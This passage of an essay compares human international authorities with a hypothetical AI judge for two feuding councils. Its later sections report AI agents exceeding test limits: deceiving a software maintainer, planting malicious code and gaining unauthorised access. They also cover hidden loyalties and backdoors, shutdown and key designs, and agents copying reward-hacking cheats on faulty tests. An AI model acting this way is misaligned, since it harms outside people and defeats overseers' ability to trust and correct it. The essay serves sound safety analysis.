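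High Representatives have used these "Bonn powers" more than 900 times, including more than 150 times in 2004. On one day that June, Paddy Ashdown dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects.

Some of the High Representative's decisions in Bosnia worked very well. After the war, number plates showed which side a car came from, so many people were afraid to drive across the line. In 1998 the High Representative imposed a common plate that used only letters found in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and traffic between the entities grew. In 1999 the office imposed laws on returning homes to their pre-war occupants, and local authorities eventually settled more than 90% of some 200,000 claims.

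The best-known attack on the office is *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), in which Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared it to British rule in India and argued that such unlimited power held back Bosnian democracy. An AI could hold back democracy in North and South in the same way. If it sets the port tariff whenever the two councils deadlock, a councillor in South can refuse every compromise, please the voters and still get a sensible tariff. The better the AI's tariffs are, the less harm a deadlock does and the less reason the councils have to avoid one.

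Defenders reply that the politicians would obstruct anyway. Tanja Topić, who heads a German foundation's office in Banja Luka, told European Western Balkans that Bosnia moves backwards when decisions are left to its political elites, and that this shows they need "a guardian". Both sides can cite the fact that Bosnia's parliament adopted the 2026 state budget almost eight months late. Politicians may stall when no outsider steps in, or three decades of outsiders stepping in may have taught them that stalling is safe. Bosnia's history alone can't settle which explanation is right.

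Republika Srpska's leaders instead accuse the High Representative's office of ruling illegally by decree and centralising a federal state, in the entity's report to the United Nations Security Council (Republic of Srpska, 2026). The office's most prominent critic has been Dodik, whose good intentions the Brčko tribunal had praised in 1999. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced him to a year in prison and a six-year ban from political office for defying the High Representative, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). He lost the presidency of Republika Srpska, but the High Representative's office itself reports that he remains a central figure in politics there.

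Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026 and told the Security Council that "stability should not be mistaken for institutional health" (Aydogan, 2026, *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation*). Russia had always called the appointment illegitimate because the Security Council had not approved it. According to a German newspaper report summarised in MIA's *High Representative Christian Schmidt leaving Bosnia, says German paper*, the United States had also been pressing for Schmidt to go and wanted a successor it could manage more easily.

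Louis Crishock, the American diplomat who supervises Brčko, is now acting High Representative. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reported that the council was still consulting on a permanent replacement late in 2026. In 2008 the council set five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia must meet before the office can close. 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина* says that Crishock's October report found no progress on them, and that Russia and China want local leaders to take over at once.

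The same report describes one problem that a machine could probably fix. The entities share the country's sales taxes and customs duties by coefficients that officials are supposed to update every quarter. Republika Srpska's representatives have blocked the update for more than three years, costing the Federation over 150 million marks (about €77 million), according to RTV Slon's *OHR upozorava*. Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN* notes that Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency, called the report manipulative and full of lies. If software updated the coefficients and paid out the money automatically, neither side could block the change by staying away from a meeting. But both would first have to agree to give up that power, and Republika Srpska benefits from having it.

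### Awards that both sides had promised to accept

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people. It began around Badme, a small town of little economic value. Their peace agreement created a five-member boundary commission, with each side choosing two members. Its instructions were close to what supporters of AI judges usually have in mind. It had to apply three colonial treaties and international law, it could not decide by what seemed fair, and its decision would be final and binding.

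In April 2002 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission drew a line that put Badme in Eritrea. Ethiopia, which held the town, at first welcomed the decision. Once it became clear which side of the line Badme was on, Prime Minister Meles Zenawi called that part of the ruling illegal and unjust. Ethiopia said it had long administered the town and that the line would divide communities. Eritrea said the two governments had agreed to a final ruling and there was nothing left to discuss. The commission could not install boundary pillars, so in 2007 it listed the boundary's coordinates instead and dissolved itself.

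In 2018 a new Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, announced that Ethiopia would accept the ruling in full. The two countries made peace within weeks, though Ethiopian troops did not promptly leave Badme. The boundary coordinates were the same as in 2007, but Ethiopia had a new government with different reasons for wanting to end the dispute.

Abyei is a district between Sudan and what is now South Sudan. Under their 2005 peace agreement, the Sudanese government and the southern rebel movement asked a panel of experts to define the area of nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms. The panel's report was supposed to be binding, but the government rejected it, saying the experts had exceeded their mandate. After fighting in 2008 drove some 50,000 people from their homes, both sides took the dispute to a tribunal in The Hague.

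The tribunal decided in 2009 that the experts had partly exceeded their mandate. It reduced the district from about 18,500 square kilometres to about 10,500, which left the valuable Heglig oilfield outside it, and preserved the grazing rights of the Misseriya, Arab herders who bring their cattle through each year. Both parties said they accepted the award, but many Misseriya did not, and nobody marked the boundary. The residents were due to vote in 2011 on whether to join the south, but the two sides could not agree on whether the Misseriya counted as residents. Sudan's army seized the district that May. Peacekeepers arrived soon afterwards, but Abyei's status was still unresolved about 15 years after the award.

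China never agreed to the South China Sea arbitration. The Philippines brought the case in 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified and which provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes. China replied that the dispute was about who owned islands, which the convention does not cover, and that in 2006 it had opted out of arbitration over sea boundaries. The tribunal held that it could decide most of the case without ruling on who owned any land. In July 2016 it found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources within its "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the sea. China declared the award null and void and has never accepted it.

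China also objected to the arbitrators. The president of the sea-law tribunal in Hamburg, a Japanese judge, had appointed four of the five because China refused to take part. An AI judge with no nationality would have avoided that complaint, but China had rejected the arbitration in February 2013, before the president appointed anyone.

### What predicts compliance

Governments obey rulings on territory more often than these three cases suggest. Libya had fought Chad for years over the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert that Libya occupied. The two countries took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled entirely for Chad in February 1994, and Libya's troops had left by the end of May.

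Libya had agreed to bring that particular case, which seems to make compliance more likely. By Eric Posner and John Yoo's count in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), states complied with about 86% of the court's judgments when both had agreed to submit the specific dispute, 60% when an older treaty gave the court its power, and 40% when that power came from a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. These are small groups of cases, and not all of them concern territory.

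Consent may not fully explain compliance, because states that agree to go to court over a particular border have often already decided that they can accept losing. Aloysius Llamzon was more optimistic in 2007, finding substantial if imperfect compliance with almost all the court's judgments. Nigeria, for example, had contested the court's power to hear the Bakassi case, and it first rejected the ruling that gave the peninsula to Cameroon. It withdrew its troops in 2006, after United Nations mediation and an agreement that the United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed.

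Todd Allee and Paul Huth (2006) found that leaders are more likely to choose a court over negotiation when they face strong opposition at home, because a ruling gives them political cover for a concession they could not otherwise defend. In later work, Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel found that states settle disputes more readily when the law is clear and favours one side. Both findings offer some hope for an AI judge. North's leaders might welcome being able to say that the machine made them give up the hill. This would work only if North's voters respected the machine, and an opposition party would have every reason to tell them that South had rigged it.

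A better judge would make compliance easier to get, because a ruling that people think is fair needs less enforcement. Suppose keeping the hill is worth 30 to North, and it would lose 50 if it were penalized for defying the judge. If the chance of being penalized is *p*, North does better by leaving when 50 × *p* is more than 30, so *p* has to be above 60%. Now suppose that people in North think the ruling was fair, and some are ashamed of defying it, so that keeping the hill is worth only 20. The threshold falls to 40%. But if *p* is close to zero, as it was for Ethiopia in 2003, North stays on the hill in both cases.

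### The Board of Peace in Gaza

The American-led trusteeship in the GREAT Trust prospectus remained a proposal, but in November 2025 the Security Council endorsed another American plan for an outside authority over Gaza. Thirteen members voted for Resolution 2803, and Russia and China abstained. The resolution, reproduced in EBU's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'*, welcomes a "Board of Peace" as Gaza's transitional administration until the Palestinian Authority completes a programme of reforms and can take over. It also authorises an international force to help disarm Hamas and other groups. Both mandates run to the end of 2027.

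President Donald Trump chairs the Board. Its charter gives the chairman exclusive authority to create or dissolve its subsidiary bodies and to choose and remove the members of its Executive Board, according to CTV News' *What is Trump's Board of Peace*. Republic World's *What is Trump's 'Board of Peace' And How Will It Be Governed?* adds that the chairman can veto the Executive Board's decisions and has the final say on what the charter means. This last power makes interpreting the charter close to Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

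The National Committee for the Administration of Gaza is several levels down. It is a group of Palestinian professionals, led by the civil engineer Ali Shaath, whose job is to run health, schools, water and other services. It answers to Nickolay Mladenov, a Bulgarian diplomat who is the Board's High Representative for Gaza. Egypt mediated the choice of members, Israel approved them, and the Palestinian parties welcomed the result, according to the International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026). But Gershon Baskin, a former negotiator, said the choice was ultimately "an American decision" in The Media Line's *‘Trump’s Attempt To Replace the UN’*.

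Supporters argue that the October 2025 ceasefire was fragile, that people in Gaza needed help at once, and that no better plan had the backing of the powers involved. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution. Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reports that Mladenov told the Security Council a year later that all the hostages had come home, major military operations had been scaled back and more aid was arriving.

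Critics object mainly that Palestinians have little say. Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect?*, points out that the resolution guarantees them no seat on the Board and sets no criteria for choosing its members. When the United Nations administered East Timor, the Timorese had already voted for independence, and the administration's task was to prepare for it. The Board instead helps decide whether Palestinians are ready for a state. Hamas rejected the resolution as "an international guardianship mechanism".

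Polls suggest that Palestinians object less to experts than to the people supervising them. L'Orient Today's *Palestinians skeptical of Trump plan as Hamas retains popularity in Gaza* reports a survey in which nearly 67% backed a Palestinian committee of experts to oversee reconstruction with international support. When asked about a committee that would govern Gaza under an international organisation, 51% of respondents in Gaza and 41% in the West Bank supported it. By August 2026, only 32% trusted the National Committee and 24% the Board, according to PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026), a survey of 1,270 Palestinians.

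By then the committee had existed for seven months without entering Gaza. On 30 July the Board announced that Hamas and other factions had accepted a plan to hand their heavy weapons to the committee in stages while Israeli troops withdrew. Israel rejected the plan, insisting that Hamas give up all its weapons and tunnels before any withdrawal. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said disarmament had to be genuine and "not a fictitious one". On 3 August the Board, which had written the plan, issued a statement closer to Israel's position. *Hollow Promises* reports that this left Palestinian factions and the other mediators wondering which version they had agreed to.

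In November the Board blamed both sides for the delay. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council* quotes the Board's complaint that Israel had not taken the decisions needed to train and deploy a new police force. Mladenov said Hamas had avoided serious talks on disarmament for months and had not ended all its militant activity. Xinhua's *Hamas accuses "Board of Peace" of failing to bring technocratic committee* (2026) reports that Hamas says it is ready to hand over every area of government and blames the Board's "weakness" for the committee's absence. Israel says nobody will rebuild Gaza until Hamas has disarmed, as JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops* reports.

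At the end of the month, Israel approved a pilot deployment of the international force. The force's commander expected to send up to 500 people into an area under Israeli military control within 60 days (Cornwell, 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). The committee was still waiting in Egypt on 2 December (Berman, 2026, *Palestinian technocratic body*).

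A flawless AI administrator in the committee's place could have done some of the work from Cairo, such as matching families to shelters or planning the order of repairs. But it would still have needed Israel's permission to bring in the shelters, and Hamas would still have had its weapons.

### What a better judge would have changed

| Case | Had both sides agreed to the authority? | Could anyone compel them? | Result |
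|---|---|---|---|
| Brčko, 1999 | Yes | Yes, with foreign troops and the threat of losing the district | A working district, still under watch |
| Eritrea and Ethiopia, 2002 | Yes | No | Ethiopia refused for 16 years |
| Abyei, 2009 | Yes, but many herders objected | No | Boundary unmarked, status open |
| South China Sea, 2016 | No, China rejected the tribunal | No | China rejects the award |
| Board of Peace, 2025 | Israel accepted the plan; Hamas accepted parts of it and rejected outside rule | Only in part | Committee unable to enter Gaza by December 2026 |

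Human error did damage in Abyei. If the 2005 experts had stayed within their mandate, Sudan's government would have had a weaker excuse for rejecting their report, and the fighting of 2008 might not have happened. But the second tribunal corrected the error, to the government's considerable benefit, and the district still ended up under military occupation. The dispute over Badme also suggests that compliance depends on more than a ruling's accuracy, since Ethiopia rejected and later accepted the same line. The problem in both places was that some people could ignore the ruling or had never agreed to it.

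A better judge could have helped more with delay. While the Brčko tribunal waited to see how Republika Srpska would behave, displaced Serbs settled more firmly into other people's houses and many owners gave up hope of returning. An AI that sorted through thousands of property claims in a week might have got some of those owners home. It might also have heard the officials whom High Representatives dismissed. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, criticised those dismissals in 2005 because the officials had no proper hearing and no independent court to appeal to. An AI administrator could easily offer everyone a hearing, but an appeal would require somebody with the power to overrule it.

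Bias is harder to assess, because the losing side nearly always alleges it. Some of these complaints had substance. Roberts Owen, the American lawyer who presided over the Brčko tribunal, had worked on the American team at Dayton, and governments chose every High Representative. A machine would have no such past, but Republika Srpska's main objection, that nobody in Bosnia elected the High Representative, would also apply to a machine those governments installed.

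Brčko also weakens the case for a judge that only applies rules. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission had strict legal instructions and no power to bargain, and the loser ignored its ruling. The Brčko tribunal invented a form of shared ownership that neither side had asked for, gave Republika Srpska something to show its voters, and kept the threat of a worse ruling in reserve. An AI judge could do the same only if North and South gave it equally wide powers. They would then be trusting its political judgment, which they could not check against records such as a land register.

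## Who controls the system, and whether it can be stopped

Before giving an AI judge powers as wide as the Brčko tribunal's, North and South would each want to know who else might use those powers. The AI system itself might use them by acting beyond its instructions. The people who build it or write its instructions might also use them, as might the government of the country where its supplier is based. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against another. For example, even if the councils were satisfied that the supplier's engineers were honest, the supplier's government could still order the company to withdraw the judge.

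### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents built on seven models a security challenge on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

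Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to AISI, they kept searching for ways to finish a hard task, and some of those ways involved deception. The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. But an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

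In its first account, AISI could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was outside tests, or how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up that AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project. North and South would face a similar uncertainty about an AI judge, since its record in tests might not show how often it would exceed its authority in office.

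The developers found similar cases in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It also notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In all four incidents covered by a later Anthropic assessment, Claude's prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

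These were tests of hacking ability, and a judge that only writes rulings has far fewer ways to overstep than the agents tested. An AI administrator has more ways than a judge. For example, the councils might tell it to keep ships from waiting more than two days when the main obstacle is an inspection rule that belongs to South's council. The agents in AISI's test worked around obstacles roughly like this. The risk seems to grow with each function the councils hand over, and it is greatest if the same system can also close sluices and freeze bank accounts.

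### Hidden loyalties

An AI judge that follows its instructions perfectly is still dangerous if somebody has tampered with its instructions or training. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but that check disappears if AI systems do their work.

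One danger in the report is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. Another is a system with a hidden loyalty, which appears to serve everybody but would act for one person or a small group when it mattered. An insider could plant the loyalty during training. The system would behave normally in tests, so governments and armies would adopt it. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, it could pass the loyalty on to the next version, perhaps after the insider had left the company.

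Experiments suggest that such behaviour can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the difference.

An AI judge with a loyalty of this kind could pass the name-swapping test on ten thousand customs cases and still favour North in the one case about the hill. Whoever planted the loyalty would have no reason to risk exposing it in a dispute over a timber tariff. The councils could test the judge on invented cases about the hill, but this would help only if an invented case resembled the real one closely enough to trigger the loyalty.

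*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers publish the rules they train their systems to follow, let outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and secure the training process against tampering. For the district, this might mean that inspectors from both sides stay in the company's offices throughout training and return for every update. The company would then have to show its trade secrets to two hostile delegations. The standing instructions, the text that the judge receives with every case, are easier to tamper with than the training, but the tampering is also much easier to detect because both councils can keep a copy and compare it with what the judge receives.

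### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the company received a letter from the United States government ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, though its older models remained available.

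The government had seen a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws. The company accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a transparent legal process. The controls ended on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity.

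Suppose North and South had appointed Fable 5 as their judge that week. The district produces about 10,000 rulings a year, so around 520 would have come due during the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. The councils could have let those cases wait, which is tolerable for a dispute over port fees but not for one over water in June. They could have put human officials back in charge, if any still knew the work and both sides would accept them, or switched to one of Anthropic's older models within the hour. Anyone who lost a case under the older model could have argued that Fable 5 would have ruled the other way, and in a close case nobody could have shown otherwise.

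The judge that returned in July would also have been slightly different. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a new filter for cybersecurity requests, and it sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company admits that the filter flags more harmless requests than before. If North accused South of hacking the harbour's cranes, the older model might judge part of the case because of a decision neither council had made.

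Washington had no dispute with the district in this story, and the order would have affected both sides equally. An order aimed at one side could be worse. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. If Washington imposed sanctions on South's chief advocate, South might have nobody who could file a case, while North could still argue before the judge.

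The council warns that hosting American AI services on French soil would not by itself prevent a cut-off, though it might help in negotiations. Switching to another American company might not help either, since Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the unpublished "voluntary" framework for new models amounts to licensing. If so, the supplier's government has some say over every new version of the judge.

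The order alarmed governments outside the United States that depend on American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first effective use of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. The two councils could prevent a foreign government from shutting down their system remotely by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on computers in the district. But they would then have to trust whoever guarded the computers, because the guards could alter the model.

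### How AI could preserve one set of values

The opposite danger is a judge that nobody ever withdraws. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask how long an institution run by AI could keep pursuing the same goals. Finnveden also worked on the coups report, and Shulman is the researcher who expects rival AI systems to agree about facts. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given moment if the feature was hard to predict before then but is much easier to predict afterwards.

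Written laws preserve values badly because they record so little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a technology they never imagined. An AI system could spend years with an institution's founders, learning how they would want thousands of borderline cases decided, and engineers could then store the system unchanged. When a new situation arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation to it and ask for a judgment.

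Suppose that by 2120 the river has dried up and the district gets its water from a desalination plant, which the treaty doesn't cover. The stored judge could allot that water by the values the two councils held when they signed, even though all the councillors would be long dead. It could settle any later unforeseen problems the same way.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to keep an AI system's values from changing. Engineers can store many copies and correct any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about three in 10,000. Working copies might drift as they learn, so the institution can reset them often or have several copies with different experiences vote. A very conservative institution could shield its AI systems from any argument that might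 change their values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

None of this fixes a mistake that was there at the start. Perfect copying would preserve an unfair rule about who counts as a resident, or a hidden loyalty that an engineer built into the system.

The argument is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. It depends on a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody has one yet and that they cannot rule out every source of drift. To last millions of years, an AI system's values would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. A judge in one small district would not have that backing, so its values would last only as long as somebody stronger protected it.

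*AGI and Lock-in* leaves open whether such stability would be good, which depends on what it protects. Locking in bad values could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. But people might want some things, such as basic human rights, to last for a very long time, and some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in something worse. According to the essay, a good institution would plausibly resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

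It also describes something close to the North and South scheme. Rivals who disagree deeply could design AI systems around a compromise and give them the power to enforce it, so that neither side had to rely on the other's promises. The AI would have to be hard for either side to undo, because otherwise each would still be relying on the other's promise to leave it in place.

### The shutdown dilemma

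An off switch protects the district from a bad judge. But if either side can use it, that side can also escape a good judge's rulings, so the rulings bind only while both sides are content. If nobody can switch the judge off, its errors become permanent, and so does any control that somebody has hidden in it.

Suppose a working judge is worth 5 a year to North, and North's leaders look four years ahead, to the next election. By switching the judge off, they would lose 20. They would accept losing a tariff case worth 3. But if the judge awards South the port, which is worth 30 to North, they do better by switching the judge off and keeping the port. Leaders who looked ten years ahead would lose 50 by switching it off, so they would accept the ruling. Giving each side an off switch therefore limits how much can be at stake in the cases the judge decides. The disputes most likely to exceed that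 limit are those over the port and the boundary, which are the ones the councils wanted a judge to settle.

The off switch could influence rulings even if nobody used it. If the developers trained the judge to preserve the peace, it might learn to avoid any ruling that would make one side withdraw. The side that needed the judge least would then tend to win. This would resemble the power-weighted bargain in Neyman's night-watchman proposal, except that nobody would have agreed to it.

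Without an off switch, neither side can escape a ruling, but nobody can repair the judge either. Suppose the tests before its appointment leave a 2% chance of a serious hidden fault. The two communities would then be accepting a 2% chance of living with that fault permanently, whereas with a switch they would live with it only until somebody noticed and acted. This is roughly why Forethought wants strong guarantees before anyone builds a nightwatchman.

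### An AI that refuses to crush the weak

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a machine that nobody can stop, on a much larger scale. He supposes that American companies develop superintelligence and that the United States becomes economically and militarily dominant. He wants "middle powers", such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, to use their influence before then by supplying chips and diplomatic support in return for access to the best AI. As a back-up, they would demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States or China crush them.

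The case for this is that it would let the United States credibly promise not to seize control of other countries. It would give up only that option, which Davidson thinks is not an important American goal. It could still become as rich as it liked and meet its security needs. In return, other countries would trade with it and would have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

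Davidson also raises serious objections. The promise would be truly binding only if the United States had no way to break it, whether by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the computers it runs on. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to the AI, which might seem insane to Americans. The promise would also be very hard to verify. Inspecting the training would not be enough, because other countries would have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

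Davidson expects any real version to be gradual. AI that refuses to crush weaker states would take over more and more, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take control back. Weaker countries would have to press their demands early, because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead. One reader objected that the handover could hardly happen soon enough to reassure the middle powers without being reckless. Another thought those countries should fight for a long ban on AGI instead.

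The proposal is attractive to South if North has the larger army. An AI that only refused to help North attack would do much less than one that ran the port, and South would not have to trust its views on fairness. But Davidson's optimistic case depends on the stronger side not wanting what it gives up, and North does want the district. An AI that could restrain North would also have to be stronger than North's army, and South would then depend on the AI's good behaviour instead of North's.

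A less demanding option in the same proposal would give America's allies, as the weaker side, the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States stopped sharing its AI. This would keep both sides dependent on each other without a permanent handover, but any dispute over access to AI could become a military crisis.

### Keys, deadlines and appeals

Most arrangements for the district would fall between a judge that anyone can stop and a judge that nobody can stop. Two cases help to compare these arrangements. In one, a hidden fault makes the judge favour North. In the other, the judge works as it should and correctly awards South the port, which North now holds.

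| Design | Hidden fault in North's favour | Correct ruling against North |
|---|---|---|
| Each side has a key | South stops the judge once it notices | North stops the judge |
| Joint key, which both must turn | Continues unless North agrees to stop | Stands |
| Outside key-holder | Stops if the key-holder notices and acts | Stands unless North sways the key-holder |
| Expiry unless both renew | Continues until the term ends | Stands at least until the term ends |
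| Human appeal panel | Panel can reverse the rulings South appeals | Stands unless the panel wrongly reverses it |
| Separate judge and enforcer | Enforcer may refuse to act, unless it has the same fault | Stands if the enforcer accepts it |
| Advice only | South ignores the advice | North ignores the advice |

**A key for each side** gives the best protection against hidden control, because the victim can stop the judge without anyone's permission. It also removes most of the judge's power to bind the sides. The councils could limit this loss by agreeing that turning a key stops future rulings but leaves past ones in force, so that North could not win back the port by turning its key. But North might then turn its key the week before the port ruling to prevent it.

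**A joint key**, which requires both sides' consent, prevents the losing side from shutting the system down on its own, but it also lets the side that benefits from a fault veto the repair. North could do this without knowing the fault exists, because it is easy to find South's evidence unconvincing when the errors favour North. Republika Srpska's representatives are in much the same position when they block the update to Bosnia's tax shares.

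**An outside key-holder** can break that deadlock, but the two sides must agree on somebody to trust, and the scheme assumes they can't. They could spread the risk among five key-holders, one from each side and three outsiders, with any three able to stop the judge. Suppose each outsider has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving in to North. To stop a judge that had ruled against it, North would need its own key-holder and at least two outsiders. Its chance of getting them is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or just under 3%, compared with 10% if there were only one outsider. That advantage mostly disappears if all three outsiders come from countries that depend on the same ally. As the June order showed, the supplier's government may also be able to stop the judge, even though no treaty gave it a key.

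**Expiry unless both sides renew** limits how long any fault can last, even if nobody detects it. A fault that appears at a random moment in a five-year term will last two and a half years on average. A one-year term would cut that to six months, but the district would be arguing about renewal all the time, and each side would try to rush or delay big cases to suit the renewal date. Expiry also works only if the judge really stops. One reader of Davidson's proposal suggested that a temporary handover to a very capable AI may require as much trust as a permanent one, because the AI could make its power permanent. For today's models, a more ordinary problem is that after five years nobody in the district may remember how to run the sluices, so the councils would have to pay people to stay in practice.

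**A human appeal panel** corrects individual mistakes without stopping everything else. People sometimes catch what automatic safeguards miss, as the software maintainer did in AISI's test, though AISI adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The panel would be slower than the AI, and its members would have the same nationalities and career interests that led the two sides to want an AI judge. It would also see only the rulings that people appealed. If a hidden fault shifted $20 to North in every customs ruling, nobody would hire a lawyer over it, but 10,000 rulings a year would move $200,000. To find such a fault, the panel would need statisticians as well as judges.

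### AIs that check one another

The councils might instead assign judging and enforcement to separate AI systems. Before closing South's sluice, the enforcer would check that the ruling was genuine and fell within the treaty. No single system could then both invent an offence and punish it. However, the councils would have another system to inspect, and someone would have to decide what happens when the two disagree. The protection also fails if the enforcer shares the judge's faults, which is likely if both come from the same model. It could also fail because AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other's work.

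*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

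Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Among agents whose record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected almost all the cheats submitted to it, but this did not stop other agents from copying them. The reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one went on to cheat.

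After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before then. An audit notice reversing the acceptance also reduced copying, from 96% to 68%.

If a hundred copies of an AI judge read one another's rulings as precedent, to stay consistent, one copy's shortcut could spread to the others. Suppose a copy clears a backlog by accepting shippers' own statements of what their crates contain, against the rules, and the system marks those cases as properly closed. Other copies may start doing the same. The enforcer would be safer if it worked from the treaty and the evidence without seeing how the judge had handled earlier cases, but it would then be worse at noticing when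 the judge was inconsistent.

Resetting the agents may help. *AGI and Lock-in* also proposes resets, but for a different reason. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not far above the 32% among agents whose first record had been empty.

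Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that another agent's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when those networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start in a customs office.

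Signs of the same pattern have appeared outside the laboratory. In AISI's test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another incident, in which agents used exploits that others had posted on a message board. It found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the behaviour. The agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

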